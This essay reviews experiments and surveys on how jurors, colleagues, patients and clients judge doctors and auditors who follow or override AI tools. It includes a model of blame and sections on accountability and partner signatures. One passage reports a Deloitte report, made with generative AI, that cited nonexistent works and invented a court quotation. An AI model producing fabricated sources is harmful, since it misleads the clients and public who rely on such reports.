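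Radiologists face a similar penalty for overriding AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. The researchers wrote two malpractice cases, one about a missed brain bleed and one about a missed lung cancer, and varied what participants learned about the AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) reports that 1,334 US adults answered yes or no to whether the radiologist met their duty of care. The table gives the share who answered no.

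| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% | about 64% |
| The AI missed it too | 50% | about 64% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it clears | 34% | 56% |
| The AI found it, but the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |

When the AI agreed with the radiologist, the verdicts did not differ significantly from those in the version without AI. Participants judged the radiologist more harshly only when the AI had found the abnormality that the radiologist missed. In a fifth version, the AI again found the abnormality, but participants also learned that half of its alarms were false, and they judged the radiologist more leniently.

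Bernstein suggests that people think of AI as magic and sympathise more with radiologists once they learn that AI makes mistakes. This explains the effect of the false alarms well, but is less convincing for the effect of the 1 per cent error rate, which makes the tool sound very good. Participants may instead have reasoned that if such a good tool also missed the bleed, the bleed must have been hard to see. That would fit what Lowe and colleagues found about auditors who followed a reliable aid.

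Jurors could easily misunderstand the 1 per cent figure, though. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, and that the tool flags 20 scans, half of them wrongly. It has found 10 bleeds and missed the other 10, which are among the 980 scans it cleared. Only about 1 per cent of the cleared scans show a bleed, yet the tool has missed half of all bleeds. The patient's lawyer would want the jury to hear both figures.

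For treatment decisions, the eight-case grid by Price and colleagues predicts that doctors are safest giving standard care, whatever the AI recommends. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on US adults. In the study's scenario, an AI system recommends a dose of chemotherapy for a woman with ovarian cancer, either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor follows the advice or gives the other dose, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision, so a higher score suggests a lower risk of liability. The researchers excluded about a third of the participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks, but the results were similar with everyone included.

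*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views matter because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table shows the average ratings in both experiments.

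| AI's advice and the doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All four groups gave the lowest average rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice and gave an unusual dose instead, as the grid predicts. The grid also predicts that a doctor who rejects non-standard advice will be rated much higher than one who accepts it, but this did not happen in any group. In 2020, US participants preferred the doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the AI's advice. Participants in the later samples rated accepting and rejecting non-standard advice about equally.

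The penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank among US adults, from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, although the two samples could differ in other ways.

The results of both experiments support the claim that a doctor who already has the AI's advice may not gain much protection by ignoring it. Both teams go further and conclude that liability law need not discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment. But neither experiment included a doctor without AI, so neither can show whether a hospital raises or lowers its doctors' risk by buying the system.

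It is also hard to tell whether participants blamed the doctor for ignoring an AI or for ignoring good advice. Because the patient was always harmed, the AI's advice was wrong whenever the doctor accepted it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants might have judged a doctor just as harshly for ignoring a correct warning from a colleague.

### When AI takes over part of the audit

The doctors in these stories still read the scan or chose the dose themselves. But in some experiments on auditors, AI does part of the job in place of a person, and simply using it can count against the auditor.

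Software that analyses all of a client's transactions often flags many exceptions, or items that look wrong, and the audit team may follow up only a sample of them. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence* (Olvera, Kipp and colleagues, 2020), jurors judged the auditors more negligent when AI chose the sample than when members of the audit team did. When AI chose it, they also thought the failure was more foreseeable and the auditors were more of a cause of it. They were harshest when AI chose the sample and no professional standard covered this kind of analysis.

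The engagement partner's contract tool does nearly the same job, so this result is discouraging. A recognised standard might help, but the US rules on items selected by computer are unclear about trained models. Opposing lawyers could therefore give a jury very different accounts of whether the partner had any rules to follow.

*The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity* (2022) reports that jurors were more likely to find auditors negligent when AI performed an audit procedure than when people did, and that the difference was larger for complex tasks. It attributes this to jurors' lower trust in the audit approach. By that reasoning, a partner would find it easier to defend using AI to match invoices to payments than to judge whether an unusual clause delays when revenue is recognized.

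Barr-Pulliam and colleagues, in *The Effects of the Internal Control Opinion*, found a result more favourable to technology, though a shaky one. They gave 800 jury-eligible Americans the transcript of a fictional trial in which a pension fund sues the auditor of a shipping company that misstated its revenue. In some versions the auditor had tested a statistical sample of shipments, and in others software had checked every shipment. They also varied whether the auditor had publicly reported weaknesses in the company's internal controls.

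Overall, 35 per cent of participants found the auditor negligent. The figure was highest, at 42 per cent, when the auditor had used sampling and reported no weaknesses. A second measure combined each verdict with the participant's confidence in it, on a scale from 0 (completely not guilty) to 100 (completely guilty). The score was about 6 points lower with the software than with sampling when the auditor had reported no weaknesses, but about 5 points higher when the auditor had reported some.

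Barr-Pulliam and colleagues treat the first of those differences as real and the second as no difference. They got p-values of 0.030 and 0.069, but they used one-tailed tests, which means they checked for a difference in only one direction. The more usual two-tailed test would roughly double both figures, so neither would meet the conventional threshold of 0.05. There was stronger evidence that reporting weak controls protected the auditor by leading jurors to put more of the blame on the company's managers and on the investor.

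The software in this experiment also checked shipments against the client's own business rules, which an auditor could explain to a jury more easily than an opaque model. It covered more transactions than a sample would. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues cite an earlier working paper by Ballou, Grenier and Reffett in which jurors viewed testing every transaction as favourably as sampling, but thought less of predictive modelling. The contract tool is closer to predictive modelling.

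AI can help an auditor whose impartiality is in doubt. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, Libby and Witz (2024) ran two experiments that varied whether a human auditor or AI performed the procedures and whether the firm had been careful to avoid looking too close to its client. Apparent conflicts had less effect on jurors' judgements of liability when the firm used AI, because jurors continued to see the auditor as objective. AI would not necessarily help a firm with no apparent conflict. Jurors might also be less reassured if they learned that the AI's vendor sold the client its accounting software.

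### Can the findings be reconciled?

The tool's reliability explains part of the pattern. Lowe and colleagues found that an aid affected blame only when it was reliable. Error rates mattered similarly in the radiology experiment. Evidence that the AI was usually right when it cleared a scan helped a radiologist who had agreed with it, while evidence that it raised many false alarms helped a radiologist who had disagreed with it.

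Jurors in the audit experiments may also have been hostile to AI partly because they were unsure how reliable it was, since jurors who don't know a tool's record have to guess how good it is. If so, an audit firm whose tool has good test results should want the jury to see them. But those results would hurt the firm if the tool had flagged the bad contract and the team had dismissed the warning.

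Whether the professional followed the AI explains most of the results for doctors. It does not explain why auditors who let AI choose the sample were judged less favorably than those who let their staff choose it, because neither group overrode anything. Agreeing with the AI also did not significantly help the radiologists unless participants were told how rarely it was wrong.

The missing factor seems to be how much work jurors can see a person doing. The radiologist always looked at the scan, whereas in some of the audit stories the AI replaced a person's judgement. Bernstein and colleagues tested something close to this in a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist disagreed. The radiologist read the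 scan once in one version, after seeing the AI's result, and twice in the other, before and after seeing it.

The share of participants who sided with the patient fell from 75 per cent when the radiologist read the scan once to 53 per cent when the radiologist read it twice, although the mistake and the patient's brain damage were the same. In the earlier experiment, 56 per cent sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. Comparing separate experiments is risky, but the second reading may have removed most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

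The extra reading may have helped because participants gave the radiologist credit for looking twice, or for forming an independent opinion before seeing the AI's. The difference matters to hospitals because a second look takes time, while hiding the AI's result until the radiologist has formed an opinion might take very little. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a radiologist who looks twice, both times after seeing the AI's result.

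Visible human work does not explain all of these results either. AI reassured Libby and Witz's jurors, but they had been given reasons to suspect the human auditors. People may prefer a professional to do the work unless they doubt that professional's honesty. This is a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the tool's reliability, the professional's response to it and the amount of human work together.

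If the conjecture is right, the engagement partner could have the team list the contracts it considers risky before it sees the tool's selection, and then test both sets. A jury would then hear that the team had used its own judgement and that the tool had added to it. Keeping the first list would take almost no work, though testing the extra contracts would take more.

### What mock verdicts can predict

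Most malpractice claims settle before trial. Tobia and colleagues point out that the likely verdict still matters, because both sides bargain with it in mind. If a hospital thinks it has a 56 per cent chance of losing a $1 million claim, it should expect a trial to cost $560,000 on average, before legal fees. At 73 per cent, the average rises to $730,000, and the patient's lawyer can ask for a larger settlement.

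But the direction of an effect in these experiments is more credible than its size, and the percentages are not forecasts of how often a defendant would lose. Real jurors hear much more evidence, including experts for each side, and deliberate before reaching a verdict. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues' participants completed the task online in an average of 27 minutes. More than a quarter could not correctly recall both how the auditor had tested revenue and what the auditor had concluded about the company's controls, and only 12 per cent had ever served on a jury.

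Even the direction of an effect can depend on the experiment's design. Barr-Pulliam and colleagues describe a 2010 study by Reffett in which jurors thought auditors more negligent if they had identified a risk of fraud and investigated it without success than if they had never identified it. When jurors saw both auditors who investigated and auditors who did not, they were less likely to blame those who had investigated. In most experiments on AI, each person reads only one version of the story. At a real trial, the defence can invite the jury to compare the auditor with a less careful one, which might reduce the penalty for ignoring an AI warning.

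Many claims never reach a jury. Judges dismiss some investor lawsuits early, arbitrators decided the Platinum Partners claim against BDO, and in England a judge hears a professional negligence claim without a jury. The German physicians offer some evidence about how expert decision-makers judge. They rated the fictional doctor's decisions about 0.7 points higher than US adults did, but they also judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting standard advice from the AI. Tacconelli and colleagues recruited these physicians from academic hospitals, and the physicians may have had less forensic experience than the experts courts usually appoint.

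Mock trials also leave out the errors that AI prevents. Suppose a group of radiologists misses ten brain bleeds a year without AI and six with it, all six of which the AI had flagged. If every missed bleed went to trial and the verdicts matched the experiment, the radiologists would lose an average of about 5.6 cases a year without AI (56 per cent of ten) and 4.4 with it (73 per cent of six). They would lose fewer cases overall, even though each mistake would be harder to defend.

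### What colleagues think

A professional can lose standing among colleagues for using AI even if nothing goes wrong. *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reported four experiments with about 4,400 participants. In one, people imagined using either an AI tool or other software at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and they were less willing to tell their manager about the tool.

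Those fears were partly justified. In another experiment, participants rated employees who had help from AI as lazier and less competent than employees who had other help or none. In a simulated hiring decision, managers who rarely used AI tended to prefer candidates who did not use it, while managers who used it often tended to prefer candidates who did. The penalty was smaller when AI clearly suited the task. An audit team that uses AI to read several thousand contracts may therefore lose less respect than a partner who uses it to draft a difficult judgement.

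Opinions about people who use AI can affect how coworkers treat them. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) found that people were less willing to help a coworker who worked with AI and tended to see them as dependent on it.

Licensed professionals judge each other in much the same way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, a large US hospital system, to rate a fictional doctor who recommends a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The doctor either used no AI, used generative AI as the main tool for the decision, or used it only to verify the decision. The clinicians rated the doctor's clinical skill and competence out of 7 and the patient's overall healthcare experience out of 5.

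| How the doctor used generative AI | Clinical skill | Competence | Healthcare experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| As the main decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

These are large differences. A doctor who used AI only for verification recovered a little over half of the lost points for clinical skill, but still scored almost a full point below one who used no AI. The same clinicians apparently valued generative AI even though they thought less of a colleague who used it. They rated it as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments, and thought a version customised for their institution would be more useful.

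Clinicians may have reasonably objected to a doctor who used AI as the main decision-making tool, because such a doctor might stop considering alternatives. That objection is weaker for a doctor who decided first and then used AI to check the decision. The lower rating for that doctor looks more like algorithm aversion, or a belief that a skilled doctor should not need to check.

Yang and colleagues collected their data in August and September 2024 from volunteers on a mailing list of about 4,000 clinicians, so their figures may not represent the profession, and attitudes may have changed since. Clinicians' attitudes matter because patients often cannot judge a specialist's skill and depend on another doctor's referral. A specialist known for relying on AI could lose patients without learning why.

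The results resemble those of the radiology follow-up in that both jurors and colleagues judged a doctor more favorably for reaching an opinion before consulting the AI. For a professional concerned about either group's judgment, when they consult the AI may matter almost as much as which tool they choose.

### What patients and clients think

Patients are also wary of doctors who use AI, though the effects are smaller. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 US adults advertisements for fictional family doctors. The advertisements either did not mention AI or said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. On a 5-point scale, willingness to make an appointment averaged 3.61 when AI was not mentioned, 3.32 for administrative use and 3.16 for diagnosis. Participants also rated the doctors who used AI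 as less competent, trustworthy and empathic.

Administrative use alone had an effect, even though using AI to schedule appointments does not make a doctor worse at medicine. But few doctors advertise that they use AI, and readers may have reacted to the advertising as much as to the AI itself. Unlike those readers, patients who hear about the tool during a consultation can ask what it does and whether the doctor checks it.

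The reaction persisted in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (2026), an experiment with 1,030 participants that compared doctors who said they used AI with doctors who said they never did. Participants rated the AI users as less warm and less competent and were less willing to see them. The effect was stronger among younger people, so it may not fade as generations that grew up with AI replace older ones.

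Audit clients may react differently, since they are companies whose executives may use AI themselves. A 2024 study in the *Review of Accounting Studies* examined how financial executives respond to AI in financial reporting and auditing, with patent valuation as its example. In its summary of the study, the Wisconsin School of Business concludes that adopting AI will not make reasonable clients think less of an audit firm's work, and that an auditor who does not use AI might be the greater risk for a client that already does.

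But executives are only one of the auditor's audiences. Investors rely on the audit opinion but usually do not know which tools the firm used, so they cannot penalise the firm for them until something goes wrong. An audit firm could therefore keep its clients happy with an AI tool for years before jurors or the press judge the tool much more harshly.

### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A 2025 case involving Deloitte's Australian firm shows how a client and the public may react when AI errors come to light. The firm had a contract worth about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps the government penalise jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the firm's report, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented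 quotation from a court judgment.

Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed in the new version that the team had used a generative AI model. In October 2025 the firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

The client thus accepted the conclusions and still got some of its money back, which is reasonable if it was paying for careful work as well as recommendations. The false references also gave readers a reason to doubt the parts they could not check, since a team that had not looked up its sources might have been careless elsewhere.

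Outsiders could easily find Deloitte's mistakes, like the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*, but people outside an audit could not so easily notice that a tool had missed an important contract. A firm that worries mainly about publicity might therefore check every footnote and spend too little time on the contracts its tool did not select, although a missed contract could cost investors far more than a false footnote.

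## How does the prospect of blame change what professionals will endorse?

Professionals who expect jurors, colleagues or regulators to judge them may take this into account before they sign. Some may refuse good advice from an AI tool because a mistake made by following the tool would look worse than one of their own. Others may accept bad advice because "the tool recommended it" gives them a defence. A single simple model of this behaviour can produce both results.

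### A model of blame

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a professional can either follow an AI tool or override it, and cares only about minimising personal blame, which includes damages, penalties and lost reputation. They will follow the tool when:

AI's error rate × blame for wrongly following it < own error rate × blame for wrongly overriding it

If the tool errs in 2 per cent of cases and the professional in 4 per cent, a professional who wants to minimise blame will follow the tool as long as both kinds of mistake attract equal blame. If a mistake made by following the tool attracts more than twice the blame, they will override it, even though it is more accurate. At two and a half times the blame, following the tool in 1,000 cases would bring 20 errors and 50 units of blame, while overriding it would bring 40 errors and 40 units. Overriding the tool would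 therefore spare the professional 10 units of blame but expose clients or patients to 20 more errors.

The prospect of blame can also lead professionals to follow a tool they should override. For example, a tool might err in 8 per cent of cases and a professional working without it in 4 per cent. If a mistake made by following the tool carries less than half the blame of one made by overriding it, the professional will follow it for protection, and the number of errors will double.

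| AI's error rate | Own error rate | Blame for wrongly following, compared with wrongly overriding | Choice | Errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | Equal | Follow | 20 |
| 2% | 4% | 2.5 times | Override | 40 |
| 8% | 4% | Equal | Override | 40 |
| 8% | 4% | 0.4 times | Follow | 80 |

Only the ratio between the two kinds of blame affects the choice. Doubling every penalty would leave each row of the table unchanged, though in practice it might lead the professional to check more carefully. The ratio probably differs between tasks. Mock jurors blamed radiologists more for rejecting a correct AI finding than for sharing the AI's mistake, but they judged auditors more harshly for letting AI choose a sample than for letting their staff choose it.

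The model does not reflect that most professionals care about their clients as well as themselves, or that few auditors know their own error rate. It also assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally likely to be discovered. But an auditor who dismisses a correct warning from the tool leaves a record of the warning in the software, whereas one who accepts a false "low risk" score may leave nothing for an investor's lawyer to find.

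### Do auditors act on evidence from AI?

An audit firm gains little from building an AI tool to challenge its clients' figures if its staff then side with the client. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tested how auditors respond to such a tool. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to management's estimates when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. The difference was clearest when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs.

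An earlier working paper on the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the design. The participants were 170 audit seniors from the four largest accounting firms, with about four years' experience on average. Each played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank's audit. The audit firm's evidence suggested that the bank had set aside too little for bad loans and so overstated its earnings by $28 million. The two sides disagreed about the value of the property securing the loans. Both agreed that old valuations needed to rise, but the bank had raised them more aggressively. The audit firm had consulted three property price indices, and the bank only the two most favourable to it.

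Some participants learned that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and others learned that it came from an AI system called Amadeus. The evidence was identical, and the firm approved both sources. The researchers also varied how the bank had reached its figures. In the more structured version, the bank applied detailed market data uniformly, and in the less structured version, it relied on the judgement of its loan officers and credit analysts. The table shows the average correction participants proposed.

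| How the bank made its estimate | Evidence from human specialists | Evidence from AI |
|---|---|---|
| More structured process | $19.8 million | $11.2 million |
| Less structured process | $22.1 million | $19.9 million |

When the bank's process looked systematic, auditors who got their evidence from the AI proposed correcting 40 per cent of the $28 million, while those who got the same evidence from people proposed correcting 71 per cent. When the process looked subjective, the source of the evidence made no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, because the auditors discounted the AI only when the client's case seemed strong. But managers choose their own processes, and one that looks systematic can still produce a biased number.

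The result is less secure than the size of the gap suggests. The analysis excluded 29 people who failed questions about which version they had read. With all 199 responses included, the researchers could no longer show that the effect of the AI depended on how structured the bank's process was. Only 4 per cent of participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it weekly may react differently.

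Fear of blame does not obviously explain the result. An auditor who accepts a biased estimate after the firm's own system contradicted it has ignored a written warning, the kind of evidence investors look for when they sue. An auditor trying to avoid blame would therefore have good reason to propose a large correction. The auditors may instead have found the AI less convincing. They did worry more about its expertise and expected its evidence to be less persuasive to management, but the pattern remained when the researchers adjusted for each concern.

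A more detailed account of the AI's work may make auditors more willing to rely on it. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a similar dispute over an insurer's claims reserve. A memo described the specialist's methods and assumptions either briefly or in detail. With the brief memo, managers again proposed smaller corrections when the specialist was an AI than when it was a human. With the detailed memo, they relied more on the AI and less on the human, which closed the gap.

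Reliance on the AI rose while reliance on the human specialist fell, which suggests that managers had trusted the human partly because the human was an expert, and became more critical once they could see the assumptions. For an opaque tool, a firm may be able to write a detailed memo about the data and the testing but not about why the tool reached a particular figure. The experiment does not show whether that kind of detail would be enough.

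### Tools that learn

Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that whether auditors prefer a fixed formula to a system that keeps changing its own rules depends on how uncertain the task is. If opacity alone put them off, they would prefer the fixed formula in either case. The study asked 100 experienced auditors to review an oil and gas company's valuation of a drilling patent. The firm's software indicated that the company should reduce its earnings by a further $10.5 million. Participants were told either that the software used fixed algorithms or that it could adapt and improve, and they saw forecasts of gas prices that either agreed closely or diverged.

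When the forecasts diverged, auditors proposed an average correction of $6.6 million if the evidence came from the learning system and $5.0 million if it came from the fixed one. When the forecasts agreed, the averages were $5.7 million for the learning system and $6.7 million for the fixed one, a difference that could easily be chance. The first difference is not strong evidence either, with a p-value of 0.06 even on a one-tailed test.

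A second experiment makes the finding more credible. Ulla and Commerford recruited 145 people with business degrees online, who estimated the patent's value before seeing the software's figure. Under high uncertainty, they too moved further towards the estimate of a learning system than that of a fixed one, and trust in the learning system appeared to explain part of the effect. Gies College of Business' *Study* (2025), a summary from Ulla's university, reports that *The Accounting Review* has published the research, and quotes Ulla as saying that how a firm describes a system can significantly influence whether people rely on it.

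That advice should make audit firms a little uneasy, because a system that keeps learning may soon differ from the version they tested. Auditors may therefore trust a tool's ability to adapt most when the firm knows least about how the adapted version will perform. A firm that advertises this ability to its staff should also tell them when it last tested the tool.

### When people have to report their answer

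Someone who expects to justify a figure might avoid a machine's advice, or might use it to look impartial. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) compares a private decision with a figure that an outsider would review. The researchers asked 410 US adults to imagine owning a house and estimate its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, and others were going to report it on a loan application. After their first estimate, they all received a lower one from either an estate agent or an online algorithm. Some also learned that the adviser was accurate 90 per cent of the time.

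The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice, from 0 (ignored it) to 1 (adopted it completely).

| Adviser and purpose | No accuracy rate given | Told the adviser was 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, deciding whether to sell | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Algorithm, reporting to a lender | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Estate agent, reporting to a lender | 0.58 | 0.79 |

People reporting to a lender felt slightly more pressure to justify the advice they used than people deciding whether to sell. They also relied more on the algorithm when no accuracy rate was given. In a follow-up, participants aiming to be objective had a stronger relative preference for the algorithm than those aiming to be accurate. This resembles the protective use of AI in the model, because an algorithm's estimate may look less self-serving than one's own.

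In the reporting task, giving the accuracy rate made people rely more on the estate agent but not on the algorithm. Aghazadeh and colleagues suggest that people who expect scrutiny notice the 10 per cent of errors and forgive them less readily in a machine. If auditors react similarly, a firm that shows staff its tool's test results may not get them to rely on it more. Staff still need those results, because relying too much on a tool with a known weakness can be worse than relying on it too little.

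Auditors discounted AI, while homeowners reporting to a lender relied on it. The auditors had to use the AI's evidence against a client who was confident in its own figure, whereas the homeowners could cite the algorithm to support a figure they were about to submit. People may find an algorithm more useful for defending their own figure than for challenging someone else's. This is a conjecture, since the two groups also differed in expertise and had very different tasks.

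None of these experiments measured blame. Those on auditors inferred reliance from the size of the proposed correction, and Ulla and Commerford also examined trust. Aghazadeh and colleagues came closest by asking about pressure to justify the advice, but mainly to check that the loan application had felt different from the sale. The mock-juror experiments did measure it, but their participants were judging someone else's decision after it had gone wrong. A better test would be to tell some auditors that juries punish reliance on AI and others that juries punish overrides, then see whether their corrections differed.

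### What professionals say about liability

Professionals often mention blame when they explain why they avoid AI. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports 16 interviews with people who work in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or who study those fields closely. The interviewees feared lawsuits, the loss of a licence and damage to their credibility. They were also unsure who would be liable, and one legal interviewee described adopting AI as "at your own peril".

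Some interviewees described the imbalance in the model precisely. A public-sector interviewee said that people can justify a human mistake in various ways, such as by citing a lack of diligence, while an algorithm's mistake is harder to explain. If so, professionals face more blame for following a tool when its output is unexplained, even if the tool errs less often. A medical interviewee said that clinicians already pay for expensive malpractice insurance, and did not want instructions from an algorithm unless its makers also relieved clinicians of liability. A vendor's promise to compensate a law firm is only partly reassuring, because the client still holds the lawyer responsible.

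The threat can be political or social as well as legal. One interviewee thought judges might avoid AI because a bad decision could hurt them in a later election. Another said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work at all.

But liability is a poor predictor of which tools people use. Lawyers can face serious consequences for missing a document, yet Yu and Talwalkar found that they use AI to search for evidence. Doctors seldom use similar tools to search patients' histories. One likely reason is that courts have accepted such software and lawyers know how to check it. However, the comparison rests on only 16 people, two of whom came from law.

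Clinicians were more hostile to AI that acts without them. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 136 US prescribing clinicians about AI that could issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. Support was 5 per cent or less for all new prescriptions. It reached 23.5 per cent only for repeat prescriptions of low-risk drugs to patients without complex conditions. About two-thirds would not permit such a system unless it referred cases to a clinician whenever its confidence was low.

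The survey measured blame, or something close to it, by asking respondents to rate the responsibility of the developer, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5 in four scenarios. In each scenario, an AI system prescribed a new drug and the patient had a serious reaction. The AI's confidence was either high or low. The AI either acted alone without revealing its confidence, or disclosed its confidence and referred the case to a clinician, who agreed and recorded why.

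On average, participants assigned more responsibility to the organisations than to the individuals in every scenario. The gap was narrowest when the AI had low confidence and the clinician approved its choice. Participants assigned slightly less responsibility (0.16 points) to a clinician who agreed with a confident AI than to one who agreed with an unconfident AI.

The difference is small and comes from an exploratory comparison, but it makes sense. Following the tool is harder to excuse when it warns of low confidence and easier when it displays high confidence. The developer controls that display, and could shift blame onto clinicians by having the system report low confidence often. A system that overstates its confidence could also encourage clinicians to approve bad prescriptions, because doing so would be easier to excuse.

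LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when they can see the AI's confidence and review the case. Their scenarios cannot separate the effects of these two conditions, because the AI revealed its confidence only when it also referred the case for review. Most of the respondents came from one university hospital system, and clinicians have an interest in assigning responsibility to somebody else. One wrote, "If providers are taking liability, they should be compensated." Still, 86 per cent of respondents already used AI in their work, so the results do not reflect only the views of people who refuse to use it.

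In *It's still 100% on me*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 US physicians. Each imagined being the senior doctor at a large hospital and using an AI tool to help choose a patient's drug and dose. The mock tool looked like an electronic health record and offered several types of explanation. The physicians saw ways it could help patients, colleagues and their hospital, but said they would avoid its recommendations because they were uncertain about their legal liability.

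Mansi and colleagues treat legal worries as part of caring for patients, rather than as simple self-interest, because a doctor who loses a licence cannot treat anyone. Besides an account of the algorithm, the physicians in their study wanted information that would help them fit its recommendations into their legal duties and usual way of working. A hospital could supply some of this without explaining how the model works, for example by stating when it expects doctors to depart from the tool and how they should record their reasons.

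These interviews and surveys show what professionals think they would do. People may overstate their fear of liability when a researcher asks about it, then use a convenient tool anyway when they are busy. They may also be reluctant to admit that they would follow a doubtful recommendation to protect themselves, so such research could easily miss the model's reverse case.

### Does accountability improve judgement?

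A signature might be worth having even if it sometimes leads to defensive choices, provided that it makes the signer think harder. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the psychological evidence in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that the expectation of having to justify a decision improves thinking only under particular conditions. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience that:

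- has views they do not know;
- cares about accuracy;
- cares about how they reached the decision more than how it turned out;
- is reasonably well informed;
- has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who know what their audience wants tend to provide it, while people who learn of the audience only after committing themselves tend to defend what they have already done. Aghazadeh and colleagues mention an auditing example in which junior staff who knew their supervisor's view on whether a company would survive were more likely to supply evidence that supported it.

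The distinction between process and outcome matters most for the engagement partner. If investors or clients judge the partner only by whether the accounts turn out to be wrong, the partner has a reason to choose whichever mistake would look less bad. An inspector who asks how the partner decided to rely on the contract tool can criticise a lucky guess and excuse a well-supported decision that failed. In the model, a good process review should narrow the gap between the blame for wrongly following the tool and the blame for wrongly overriding it, because the partner would need equally good reasons for either choice.

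Process reviews also have a weakness, because partners who know that inspectors like to see a note recording "human judgement" can write one without exercising any judgement. An inspector would learn more by asking an unexpected question, such as which kinds of contract the tool handles badly.

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how accountability affects people's use of automated advice. Students performed a simulated flight task with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report a problem the instruments showed, or recommended an action the instruments contradicted. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer of these recommendations.

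This supports the idea that a signature can reduce automation bias, with two reservations. The students could check the aid against reliable instruments, but an engagement partner has no instrument that shows whether the tool has ranked a contract correctly. Students are also easier to make accountable than professionals, who already feel accountable. In an earlier simulator study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues (1998) found that externally imposed accountability did not reduce such errors. Pilots who personally felt accountable for how they worked with the automation did check it more and make fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

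### Does naming the partner help?

Regulators have tried to make audit partners feel more accountable by attaching their names to audits. The UK began requiring the individual partner to sign the audit report for financial years starting from April 2008. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li, in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), compared UK companies before and after the change. Unusual accounting adjustments that can make profits look better became smaller, companies became less likely to narrowly reach an earnings target, and auditors issued more qualified opinions, which state a reservation about the accounts. Audit fees also rose.

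The new rule coincided with the financial crisis, which could have made auditors more cautious anyway. Carcello and Li therefore compared UK companies with others that the rule did not affect, and still found an improvement. But Blay and colleagues (2014), who studied a similar requirement in the Netherlands, found no evidence that audits got better.

Since 2017, the US has required audit firms to name the partner in charge of each public-company audit in a form filed with the PCAOB, although the firm still signs the opinion. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared affected audits with several control groups and found little sign that disclosure had improved audit quality in its first years.

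A form in a database may feel less personal than a signature on the report. American partners already faced inspections, lawsuits and reviews by their own firms, all of which could identify them without the form, so disclosure may have added little pressure. Researchers also have to infer audit quality from signs such as unusual accounting adjustments, which would probably not reveal whether a partner had questioned a particular AI output.

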